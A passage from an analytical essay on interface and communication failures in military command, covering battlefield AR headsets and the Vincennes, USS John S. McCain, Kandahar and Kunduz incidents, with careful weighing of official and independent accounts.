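Command work would also be harder to predict than the customer's choice, because the ingredients were all visible and the customer was certain to request one of them. A commander may look at a map for several minutes without wanting to order anything, and the most important location may be off the screen. Even a correct prediction would identify only the object, not the intended action. A long look at a bridge could come before an order to cross it, guard it or destroy it.

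### Headsets from 2025 to 2026

Microsoft developed the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a battlefield headset, for the US Army. It combined a see-through display with night vision, navigation and a link to the soldier's weapon sight. Soldiers complained that it was heavy and made them nauseous. The programme could have cost up to $22 billion.

DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that in April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of the IVAS contract to Anduril, a US defence company. The Army also cancelled an operational assessment of the latest version planned for that month and stopped further testing and production. The successor is called Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC).

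DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) gives the most detailed account of Anduril's device. The first version has display glasses, a night-vision sensor bar, a computer, a battery and a hand controller. Holding a button briefly brings up basic information, and holding it longer brings up more. An Anduril executive said the redesign had cut some functions from about 21 clicks to two. The long hold works much like dwell time in gaze control, but users are less likely to hold a button by accident than to look at something unintentionally.

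In August 2026, Anduril was still researching voice control internally. Army Rangers had tried the glasses that summer at the company's test site in Seattle, but Anduril was waiting for Army permission to quote their feedback. The executive said the first version was not right for use at night. Testing of a redesigned version should begin in early 2027, and a production contract could follow in fiscal year 2028.

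Anduril makes larger claims for EagleEye, its own family of headsets. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, describes in Defense Daily a future in which everybody wears such a headset and uses it to "command and control everything". Army Technology reports that the company aims to reduce the weight soldiers carry and the mental demands on them. Majumdar, in *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*, quotes the head of Anduril Australia as saying that the US Army would test EagleEye in 2026.

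RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes EagleEye as a complete helmet that Anduril is developing with its own money alongside the SBMC glasses. The Rangers' trial of the glasses therefore does not test the helmet. A soldier would speak an ordinary sentence, such as a request to evacuate a casualty, and a large language model would turn it into digital commands. Control by eye movements and light taps is a later aim. VR & AR Wiki's *Anduril EagleEye* already lists eye tracking and head gestures as inputs, but a wiki's specification table is weak evidence that they work in the field.

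Former soldiers and analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, doubt that the headset will reduce mental demands. They worry that soldiers will lose concentration if they must listen to the radio, read graphics and watch their surroundings at the same time. Nieberg's *The battery for this next-gen headset is built into the ballistic plate* describes a display with compass markers, messages from commanders and labels on people and places. A useful test would measure how quickly soldiers notice an unexpected enemy with this display on and off, rather than only ask whether they like it.

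Rivet, another SBMC contractor, has delivered 70 prototypes of its smart glasses to the Army, Military Times reports in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). Its chief executive, Dave Marra, wants soldiers eventually to use "common language, not command language" to command AI agents that control robots and drones. In his example, a soldier tells a drone that there is a target over "that hill" and asks it to circle there and send back video.

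Gaze could help identify the hill, but the target is behind it, where the soldier can't look, so the tracker can't show how far beyond the crest the drone should search. The order also doesn't specify how close the drone may go or whether the enemy may see it. If the purpose is to prepare an ambush, a drone that circles low over the target will get excellent video but ruin the ambush by alerting the enemy.

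## Two warships: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS John S. McCain in 2017

Even with ordinary buttons and screens, a crew can lose control of events if the system changes something and nobody notices. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. A few minutes earlier, the ship's combat system had changed the airliner's identifying number and given the old number to another aircraft. Whether this contributed to the shootdown is still disputed. On 21 August 2017, near Singapore, the destroyer *John S. McCain* lost steering at one console through a state error when sailors unintentionally moved control to another. The sailor at the first console thought the steering had failed, the ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten of the crew died.

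### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the US frigate *Stark* by mistake the year before. Under rules of engagement revised after that attack, captains did not have to wait to be shot at before they fired. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) also cites intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend and Iran's recent move of F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared.

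On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser *Vincennes*. The ship was in a gun battle with the boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Its Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and gave each a four-digit track number. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry reconstructed the flight from the Aegis data tapes, recorded radio warnings and testimony.

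| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude on the tapes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | *Vincennes* detects the airliner and numbers it 4474 |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The frigate *Sides* reports it as 4131, and the *Vincennes* system adopts that number |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The crew identify it as an F-14 |
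| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | *Vincennes* tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; HMS *Manchester* reports another aircraft as 4474 |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; one console calls up 4474 for five seconds |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles, over 11,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin on the captain's circuit about now |
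| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | It hits the airliner |

Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other into position. The turn sent loose gear falling in the combat information center, where the crew followed the battle on screens. Rogers left monitoring aircraft to an officer beside him, who relied on headset reports from petty officers at other consoles.

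### How the airliner became an F-14

A ship sends a radio signal to an approaching aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder returns a code. Airliners and military aircraft can both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. At about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 transmitted an ordinary Mode III code throughout, and the ship's computer never linked a Mode II code to it.

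The Department of Defense inquiry traced the code to the way the controls worked. The supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the range gate, the zone from which his equipment accepted replies, stayed at Bandar Abbas because an operator had to move it by hand. By 06:50 the airliner was 13 miles closer to the ship than when the radar first detected it. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. If so, a genuine code was attached to the wrong aircraft, which is a reference error. The inquiry recommended making the gate follow the selected aircraft automatically.

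An operator then put the label "F-14" on the large display that Rogers and his senior officers used. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody changed the label. The supervisor had checked the airline schedule, but it was little help because the flight left 27 minutes late. The display also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Flight 655 was three to four miles from the centre, well inside the airway, but Rogers thought that distance was unusual for an airliner.

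The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. Some of those on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would not have taken to mean their own plane. Others, on the civilian distress frequency, gave the aircraft's course, speed and altitude, but the inquiry could not establish whether the pilots were listening.

The crew also struggled with the weapon controls. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the requests failed because the officer who had to authorise them had not completed the sequence. The system kept prompting that officer to select a weapon, but he kept pressing "engage". He found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the firing key. His console also showed the airliner's true altitude, but he spent much of the last minute working out which button to press.

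### Why the crew reported a descent

The tapes show that Flight 655 climbed until the missile hit it. Altitude reports to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed data on aircraft to the rest of the team, then began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The ship's account later that day gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and said it was descending at 445 knots. The tapes recorded it at 12,950 feet and 385 knots at launch.

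To explain the difference, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearings had closed. The inquiry relied heavily on their advice when it concluded that stress, fixation on one task and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The experts' term was "scenario fulfillment", which means that people who expect a particular course of events unconsciously alter new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run and expected it to dive, so he reported that it was diving.

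The Department of Defense inquiry also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the coordinator read out the range and others took it for the altitude, or he confused the two himself. The tapes make this quite plausible. At 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so for a few seconds its distance in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were almost the same number. Anyone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" and expected altitudes would have thought the aircraft was descending. The coordinator remembered it at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, which was nearly 3,000 feet too low. Stress would make such a slip more likely, but this explanation doesn't require anyone to have rejected correct data.

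Some of the false altitudes came from memory. One supervisor recalled a reading of 7,800 feet at six miles, but the inquiry found that he had probably seen it 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief in a descent, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached it independently. Suppose a report of descent is five times as likely from an attacking aircraft as from an airliner. Under Bayes' rule, three independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by 125, but one report repeated twice would multiply them by only five.

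Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably was not, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings.

On *Sides*, about 18 miles away, Captain David Carlson saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft harmless. He considered how close it would come to his ship, how poorly suited an F-14 was to attacking ships, and the absence of radar signals from it. Two of his crew had already taken it for an airliner carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They said they reported this, but the officer in charge did not remember hearing it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Carlson did not pass on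 his own judgement because he assumed *Vincennes* had a better picture.

Carlson later blamed the attitude of the cruiser's crew. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he says he suspected that they wanted to show what Aegis could do. The comparison with *Sides* supports the view that expectation shaped what the *Vincennes* crew saw, but it isn't a controlled test, because the aircraft was not flying towards *Sides* and *Sides* was not fighting gunboats.

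### The track number that changed

Rogers gave another explanation for the reports of a descent in a talk and interviews between 1990 and 1992. Dotterway (1992) describes it in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

US and allied ships shared their tracks over a data link, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474, from its own block. When *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131, the Aegis software automatically matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators. Meanwhile the destroyer *Spruance*, in the Gulf of Oman, had given the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet. HMS *Manchester* then joined the link and passed that track to *Vincennes*.

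With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the four digits on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The console displayed the A-6, and the answer came back that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. This was correct for the A-6, but Rogers had asked about the airliner.

The inquiry's timeline confirms much of this. It records the change from 4474 to 4131, the reuse of 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a fire-control console that called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The A-6 was then at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the supposed F-14 at 445 and 450 knots, much closer to the A-6's speed than to the airliner's 380 or so. This match is the best evidence for Rogers's account, but the witnesses testified more than a week later and may have picked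 up the figure from the ship's report, which had already given 445 knots.

The inquiry found that no crossover of track numbers occurred, because no two aircraft shared the number 4131. This does not contradict Rogers, whose account concerns the reuse of a different number, 4474.

There is much less evidence that the wrong answer reached Rogers and affected his decision. His question does not appear in the inquiry's minute-by-minute timeline, which shows only one console calling up the A-6. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the console called it up, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. The reports of falling altitude on Rogers's circuit began at about that time and continued until launch, so the later ones can't have come from the A-6's data. However, one operator remembered announcing a descent on another circuit when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away. That fits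 Rogers's account better, and an early wrong answer could have led the others to expect a dive.

Dotterway argues that several crew members were looking at the A-6, so stress mattered less than the inquiry concluded. She plotted the altitudes that witnesses remembered against time and found a weak downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49. When she removed the observations that roughly agreed with the airliner's real path and a few that fitted neither aircraft, the correlation strengthened to −0.84. But removing the points that show a climb leaves points that show a descent, whatever caused the errors. The stronger correlation therefore doesn't favor the A-6 explanation over misread ranges or scenario fulfillment.

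The Naval History and Heritage Command nevertheless presents the track-number story as fact. Reuben Pitts, who led the inquiry's analysis of the Aegis data, was less satisfied with written accounts of the incident. Johns Hopkins APL (2009) announced a talk in which he would counter several "myths" but did not list them. Rogers described the number as one piece of a larger puzzle. The renumbering is well documented, but its effect on his decision is not proven.

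The hazard was real in either case, and simple changes could reduce it. The software could announce when a number changes and keep the old one out of use for several minutes. Operators could also include the range in every answer. The console listed the A-6 at 110 miles, and nobody who heard that figure would have mistaken the A-6 for the aircraft 20 miles away. In Afghanistan in 2001, a GPS receiver similarly replaced a target's coordinates without anyone noticing.

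### Men, machines and displays

Navy leaders feared that the Department of Defense inquiry would discredit Aegis, but Time reported in 1988 that the leaked findings blamed the operators. The inquiry judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. It also found no negligence by the crew and held Iran partly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

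The display worked as designed, but the large screens could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers could learn whether the aircraft was climbing only from a small readout at a console or from someone telling him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked the Navy to look at adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen and separating crucial information from the rest. Crist pointed out, correctly, that the officer beside Rogers could have checked the altitude by glancing at his own console. But that officer was also talking to the ship's superiors by radio, and a design that depends on a busy person looking at the right moment will sometimes fail.

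### Research on decisions under stress

The Office of Naval Research then set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, trace it to both the *Vincennes* and *Stark* incidents. *Vincennes* fired at a harmless aircraft, while *Stark* did not fire at one that attacked it. A display or training course that merely made crews slower to shoot would have helped prevent the first error but made the second more likely.

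The programme built a six-workstation simulator of an Aegis cruiser's combat information center for its experiments. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes baseline tests that put experienced naval officers into busy peacekeeping scenarios near a coast. The existing displays served these officers poorly. The inquiry had criticised one officer on *Vincennes* as inexperienced, but the tests suggest that experience alone would not have solved the problem.

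The researchers then built a prototype display with six modules, based on two accounts of how experts decide. In recognition-primed decisions, an officer recognizes a familiar kind of situation and does what usually works. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer assembles the evidence into a story and checks whether it is consistent. Recognition is fast, but on *Vincennes* it led officers to mistake the airliner for an F-14. A display designed for explanation-based reasoning could have shown the aircraft's steady climb, civilian transponder code and position inside an airway next to the F-14 label, so that the officers had to account for this evidence before they fired.

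McCarthy and colleagues report that several of the programme's training methods improved individual and team performance in experiments. In one, on tactical teams, training made a significant difference, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. Participants in a laboratory are in no real danger, so this result doesn't refute the inquiry's finding, but it shows how hard the finding is to confirm by experiment. After seven years of work, Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to study the new displays and the training together. A combined test is needed because a crew with a better display may benefit less from the training, or may need a different kind.

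### A steering failure that had not happened

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the westbound lane of the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. The helmsman steered the ship and set its engine power from touch-screen controls. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, noticed at 5:19 that the helmsman was struggling to do both jobs. The current was pushing the ship off course, and the helmsman was holding one to four degrees of right rudder to compensate. Sanchez ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles at another console while the helmsman kept the steering.

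The order was sensible and everyone understood it. But in carrying it out, the watchstanders also moved the steering to the lee helmsman's console and separated the two throttles, which sailors call "unganging" them. Unganged throttles control each propeller separately instead of changing the power on both together.

The helmsman's console no longer moved the rudder, and he reported that he had lost steering. The ship could still be steered from the other console the whole time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that the steering was in backup manual mode. This mode lacked a safeguard against accidental transfers, so one console could take control of the steering without any action at the other.

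The lee helmsman then tried to slow the ship. According to Task & Purpose's account of the NTSB report, the throttles were no longer linked, and the starboard propeller kept turning much faster than the port one. This pushed the bow to port, towards the tanker. Sailors in after steering, a backup control position near the stern, took over and briefly turned the rudder to port. The NTSB concluded that the apparent loss of steering, the uneven thrust and this rudder movement together put the destroyer in front of *Alnic MC*.

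The ships collided at 5:24, about three minutes after the helmsman first believed he had lost steering. At its speed of 18 knots, the destroyer would travel about 1.7 kilometres in that time. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's full accident report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

Two mistakes about the state of the controls compounded each other. The helmsman turned his wheel when his console no longer controlled the rudder, and the lee helmsman moved a throttle that slowed only one propeller because the throttles were no longer linked. Reading back the captain's order would not have caught either mistake. The crew needed to see which console controlled the rudder and whether the throttles were linked.

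### Interface or oversight?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It listed as contributing factors the use of backup manual mode, the bridge team's loss of situational awareness, and the team's failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which required the crew to warn nearby ships.

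The board discusses the touch screens in its numbered findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted, but not in this statement of cause. One finding states that the design of the steering and thrust controls made the operators' errors more likely. The full report calls the transfer of thrust, one propeller at a time, "unnecessarily complex". It adds that the lee helmsman could not feel on the touch screen that the throttle settings differed. With two physical levers, the helmsman would have felt that only one had moved.

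Miller, Rose and colleagues (2019) go further in *The Navy installed touch-screen steering systems to save money* and argue that flawed technology set the crew up for disaster while the Navy blamed the sailors. According to the trade publisher Riviera, touch screens let a crew send steering and throttle control to different stations on the bridge, but also make it possible to do so by accident.

There is also a strong case for blaming training and oversight. The crew did not know the steering system well, and several watchkeepers were severely fatigued, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. Miller and colleagues describe a sailor who was steering the destroyer four months after he joined the Navy. The captain chose to rearrange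 the controls while close to other ships, which the NTSB said increased the risk. Professional Mariner reports that he pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018.

The interface best explains why steering control moved to another console and the throttles separated, while poor training and fatigue best explain why nobody corrected this within three minutes. A sailor who knew the system would have checked which console had control. Interface and oversight failures also overlap, because the Navy chose the consoles, allowed crews to use a mode without the safeguard, and wrote the inadequate procedures.

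The design deserves more emphasis than the statement of probable cause gives it if the aim is to prevent another accident. Sailors change ships and forget their training, and fatigue weakens the skills they need to regain control. A console that requires confirmation before it takes over the steering works equally well for a tired crew. Records of accidental transfers on other destroyers with the same controls would help to show whether training or design was the main weakness. If such transfers were common and crews usually corrected them within seconds, the records would point to training on *John S. McCain*. If other crews were also slow to notice, they would point to the design.

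In August 2019 Navy officials announced that they would replace the touch-screen controls on destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in summer 2020. The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that crews had asked for this in a survey after the collision. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw ships at Naval Sea Systems Command, said that the fleet complained most often about the digital throttle and that the Navy had made the controls "overly complex".

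Physical throttles make mismatched power easy to see and feel, but a crew can still transfer steering to another station by accident. That risk depends on the steering mode and the transfer procedure. To reduce it, the NTSB recommended that destroyers use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, and that the Navy write down how to transfer control.

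## Two air strikes in Afghanistan: the wrong coordinates and the wrong building

The captains of the two warships were in the same room as the people who carried out their orders. In an air strike, a controller on the ground asks an aircrew kilometres away to release a weapon, and often neither can see what the other sees. On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar, a controller reportedly sent a US B-52 bomber his own position instead of the enemy's. The bomb killed three US soldiers and at least five Afghans. On 3 October 2015, in Kunduz, a US gunship crew received the right coordinates and read them back correctly, then destroyed a hospital more than 400 metres from those coordinates.

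### The nine-line request

US and allied controllers request close air support, meaning strikes near friendly troops, in a fixed nine-line format. The fixed order lets a crew write the request down under stress and notice if something is missing.

| Line | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Point where the attack run begins | Point "Ford" |
| 2 | Heading from there to the target | 340 degrees |
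| 3 | Distance from there to the target | 12 nautical miles |
| 4 | Target elevation | 3,600 feet |
| 5 | Target description | Troops dug in on a ridge |
| 6 | Target location | 42200 east, 17032 north |
| 7 | How the controller will mark the target | No mark |
| 8 | Friendly troops, relative to the target | Southwest, 2,000 metres |
| 9 | Route out after the attack | Left turn to the north |

Crews already overhead often skip the first three lines. The controller adds any restrictions, such as a direction from which the aircraft must not attack. The crew then reads back at least the elevation, the location and the restrictions. The controller checks these against what he sent, then clears the attack. Gunships, which circle their targets, usually work from a shorter call for fire that also gives the position of friendly troops.

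Readback works well against mishearing. If the crew writes 42900 for 42200, the target moves 700 metres, but the controller hears the wrong digit when the crew reads the number back. If crews misheard one location in 100 and controllers missed one wrong readback in 20, only one request in 2,000 would go ahead with a misheard location. This estimate does not cover numbers that were wrong before the controller spoke, or mistakes the crew makes with a correct number.

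### A new battery north of Kandahar

On the day of the strike, US Special Forces were fighting alongside the militia of Hamid Karzai, who was named that day to head Afghanistan's interim government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, Taliban fighters held ridges across a river, and an Air Force controller calculated the distance to them and radioed the coordinates. A B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb, which steers to whatever coordinates it is given.

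A GPS receiver measures only its own position. To locate a target, the controller adds the target's distance and direction:

E(target) = E(own) + d × sin β

N(target) = N(own) + d × cos β

E and N are distances in metres east and north on the map grid, d is the distance to the target and β is its bearing, measured clockwise from north. Say the controller in the table stands at 41200 east, 15300 north, and the ridge is 2,000 metres away on a bearing of 30 degrees. The target is then 1,000 metres further east and 1,732 metres further north, at 42200, 17032.

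According to the Los Angeles Times, defence officials later concluded that the airman had changed the receiver's batteries and had not entered the target again. After a battery change, the receiver automatically displayed its own location. In the example, the screen would have gone from 42200, 17032 to 41200, 15300, which has the same format and is also a plausible target location. This was a state error, like the loss of steering on *John S. McCain*, because reading out the number on the screen would have been right if the receiver had still been showing the target.

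No public official report appears to confirm the battery account. On the day of the strike, a Pentagon spokesman did not know whether the troops or the aircrew had used the wrong coordinates or the bomb had gone astray (Rhem, 2001, *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds*). Hunter Keeter, a defence journalist, reported that US Central Command and the Air Force had assembled a team to review the incident. Unnamed officials then gave the press the battery explanation, and Time repeated it as fact in 2014.

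The account fits where the bomb fell, about 100 metres from the troops. In the example, no single misheard digit could move the target that close to the controller, because both coordinates would have to change. A fault in the bomb remains possible, but it would have had to bring the bomb that close to the troops by chance.

All the accounts report three US dead, but they differ on how many Afghans died. Rhem reported five Afghans dead and 19 Americans injured, and PBS NewsHour's *Three U.S. Soldiers Killed in "Friendly Fire" Incident* (2001) also reported five Afghan deaths. Frontline's *Friendly fire* later reported that at least 23 of Karzai's fighters were killed. The early figure is probably too low, since officials gave it within hours of the strike.

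A readback could not have exposed this mistake, because the crew would have repeated 41200, 15300 and the controller would have confirmed the numbers from his screen. Two other lines might have exposed it. If he had taken the ridge's elevation from a map, it would not have matched the ground at his own position. If he had read it off the same receiver, the elevation and coordinates would both have been wrong but would have matched each other. Line 8 would have placed friendly troops 2,000 metres southwest of the "target", where there were none, but the crew could have known that only from another source.

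### How a field became a hospital

The Taliban took the city of Kunduz on 28 September 2015. US Special Forces and Afghan units fought back in and held the provincial police chief's compound. On the night of 2 October an Afghan unit set out to secure a building 506 metres southwest of the compound that belonged to Afghanistan's intelligence service, the National Directorate of Security (NDS). Neither the US ground force commander nor his controller could see the building from the compound. An AC-130U, a gunship that fires from its side as it circles, flew in support.

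U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the strike from the aircraft's recordings and interviews. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so its crew missed their briefing and had no charts of protected sites. At 6:47 p.m. staff emailed them material showing the hospital, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The email had not reached the crew when a communications system on the aircraft failed at 9:09 p.m. Nobody checked whether it had arrived, and nobody radioed the information to the crew.

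Because of the failure, headquarters also lost its main way of following the aircraft in real time. On the ground, one of the controller's devices was out of action because of a battery shortage. Censors removed the device's name from the public version, but it was probably the receiver for the gunship's video.

A threat from the ground had pushed the gunship into a wider orbit, where its sensors were less accurate. The controller radioed the coordinates of the NDS building and the navigator read them back correctly. When the crew pointed their television camera at those coordinates, they saw an open field 329 metres west of the building.

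The crew looked nearby for a more plausible target and found a large compound, which was the hospital, about 300 metres from the field. The fire control officer entered it as the new target location. The navigator told the controller about the field and the compound, and asked whether the compound was the objective. The question went through the commander to the Afghans, and fifteen seconds after the navigator asked, the controller replied that it was. The navigator never gave the compound's coordinates, so nobody on the ground could compare them with the originals.

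Later the gunship moved directly overhead, and the camera operator entered the original coordinates again. This time the camera pointed at another large compound, which was the real NDS building. The operator told the crew he wanted them to be "100% sure" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy" and the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which was no longer true. The controller had said he had "great confidence" in the coordinates, which were correct.

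The crew had looked for another building only because the coordinates seemed wrong. Once the coordinates pointed to a large walled compound, the crew no longer had a reason to prefer the other building, but they stayed with it and asked for a better description of the target. The description passed from an Afghan source through an interpreter to the commander, then to the controller and the navigator. It mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched main gate, which U.S. Forces-Afghanistan notes would fit a typical Afghan urban area.

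The navigator asked which side the gate was on, and the controller said north. One crew member later wrote that they then knew "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the right compound. The hospital had a covered vehicle gate on its north side, but the NDS building's only vehicle gate was on the south. The mistake could have entered at any link in that chain.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the reported north gate against the coordinates. The wall and the buildings fitted both, so they did not help to distinguish between the two compounds. To take invented figures, suppose the report of a north gate was 20 times as likely if the objective was the hospital, and coordinates falling directly on the NDS building were 1,000 times as likely if the objective was that building. The combined evidence would still favour the NDS building by 50 to 1. Precise coordinates should normally outweigh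 a description relayed through four people.

Just before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building. The controller couldn't see the building, but the question gave him the answer, and he confirmed it. If the navigator had asked what shape the main building was, a wrong or hesitant reply might have revealed the mix-up.

### Orders that nobody understood the same way

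The order was no clearer than the description. The controller first asked the crew to "soften the target". When they asked what he meant, he said the commander wanted to "destroy targets of all opportunity that may impede partner forces' success". Two of the crew then compared what they each thought "target of opportunity" meant. The controller never gave the crew a nine-line request or a call for fire.

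The commander told investigators that he mainly wanted to defend US and Afghan forces, and that he believed enemy fire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near its objective. But the convoy was about nine kilometres away, and the gunship crew could see that nobody was attacking it. The crew had also watched the hospital for most of 68 minutes and seen no hostile act there. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan rejected the commander's account as implausible and found that the rules of engagement did not authorise the strike.

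So the strike combined a reference error with a scope error. If the crew had noticed that they had the wrong building, they would have spared the hospital but might still have attacked the intended building without authorisation.

### Nineteen minutes to stop

Only the crew knew the coordinates of the compound they were aiming at until 2:07 a.m., when the electronic warfare officer radioed them to the air headquarters. The headquarters did not acknowledge the coordinates, read them back or plot them. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. The hospital had been on the US military's no-strike list of protected sites since October 2014. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates again on 29 September, and at least 35 people in the US and NATO commands had received them. But the crew did not have ready access to the list, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma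 Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

At 2:19 an MSF representative phoned the special operations task force to report that an air strike was hitting the hospital. The task force's operations centre asked the gunship for its target coordinates and received them, but did not order the crew to stop. Someone then asked over the radio whether the strike had affected "the Kunduz Trauma Center to the south". The crew replied that it had not, because all their fire had landed on the T-shaped building or inside its compound. The question implied that the hospital and the target were different places, so the crew's honest answer made the mistake harder to notice.

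At 2:33 a task force officer who had checked the location with MSF told the operations centre, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." The gunship fired its last round at the hospital at 2:37, and the controller called a ceasefire at 2:38, 19 minutes after MSF's first call. The crew fired 211 rounds in all, about 130 of them after MSF's first call if the rate of fire was steady.

The first section's rule for when to ask a question also applies to when to pause. Suppose the officers who took the call thought the gunship was 90% likely to have the right target. Pausing would still have been worthwhile if firing on a hospital was more than ten times as bad as a few minutes' delay. The convoy was still kilometres from its objective, so the delay would have done very little harm.

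### Where the US and MSF accounts differ

MSF published its own review, MSF (2015), from staff debriefings, phone records and photographs.

| | US investigation | MSF |
|---|---|---|
| Firing began | 2:08 a.m. | Between 2:00 and 2:08 a.m. |
| Firing ended | 2:38 a.m. | Between about 3:00 and 3:15 a.m. |
| Deaths | At least 30 | 42 in the later count |
| Markings | MSF flags on the roof, but no red cross or red crescent | Two flags on the roof and one at the entrance; the building was brightly powered in a dark city |
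| Fighting at the hospital | The crew saw no hostile act | None; staff described a calm night |

The Pentagon first said the strike lasted 29 minutes, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF hospital a tragic but avoidable accident, Pentagon finds* (2015), and the full investigation put the figure at 30 minutes and eight seconds. The aircraft's recordings are the best evidence of when its guns fired. MSF's phone log mostly shows what its staff in Kabul and New York knew at the time. At 2:56 MSF texted its contact at the NATO mission to insist that the strikes stop, and at 2:59 he replied, "I'll do my best". This is hard to explain, because by the US account the firing had ended 21 minutes before his reply. Either he had not heard that it was over, or the strike lasted longer than the US investigation found.

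The death counts probably differ because the 30 is an earlier count, so they don't conflict in the same way. MSF (2016) gives 42 killed, including 14 of its staff. US Central Command relied mainly on MSF for its own figures and did not verify them independently.

MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack appeared to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", though MSF acknowledged that it did not have the view from the cockpit. In its review, MSF stressed how precisely the fire hit the main building. That precision can't settle whether the crew meant to attack a hospital, because careful aim at the wrong building would have caused the same damage. The crew's recorded confusion about which compound they were looking at is much better evidence, and it supports the US conclusion that they did not know the building was a hospital.

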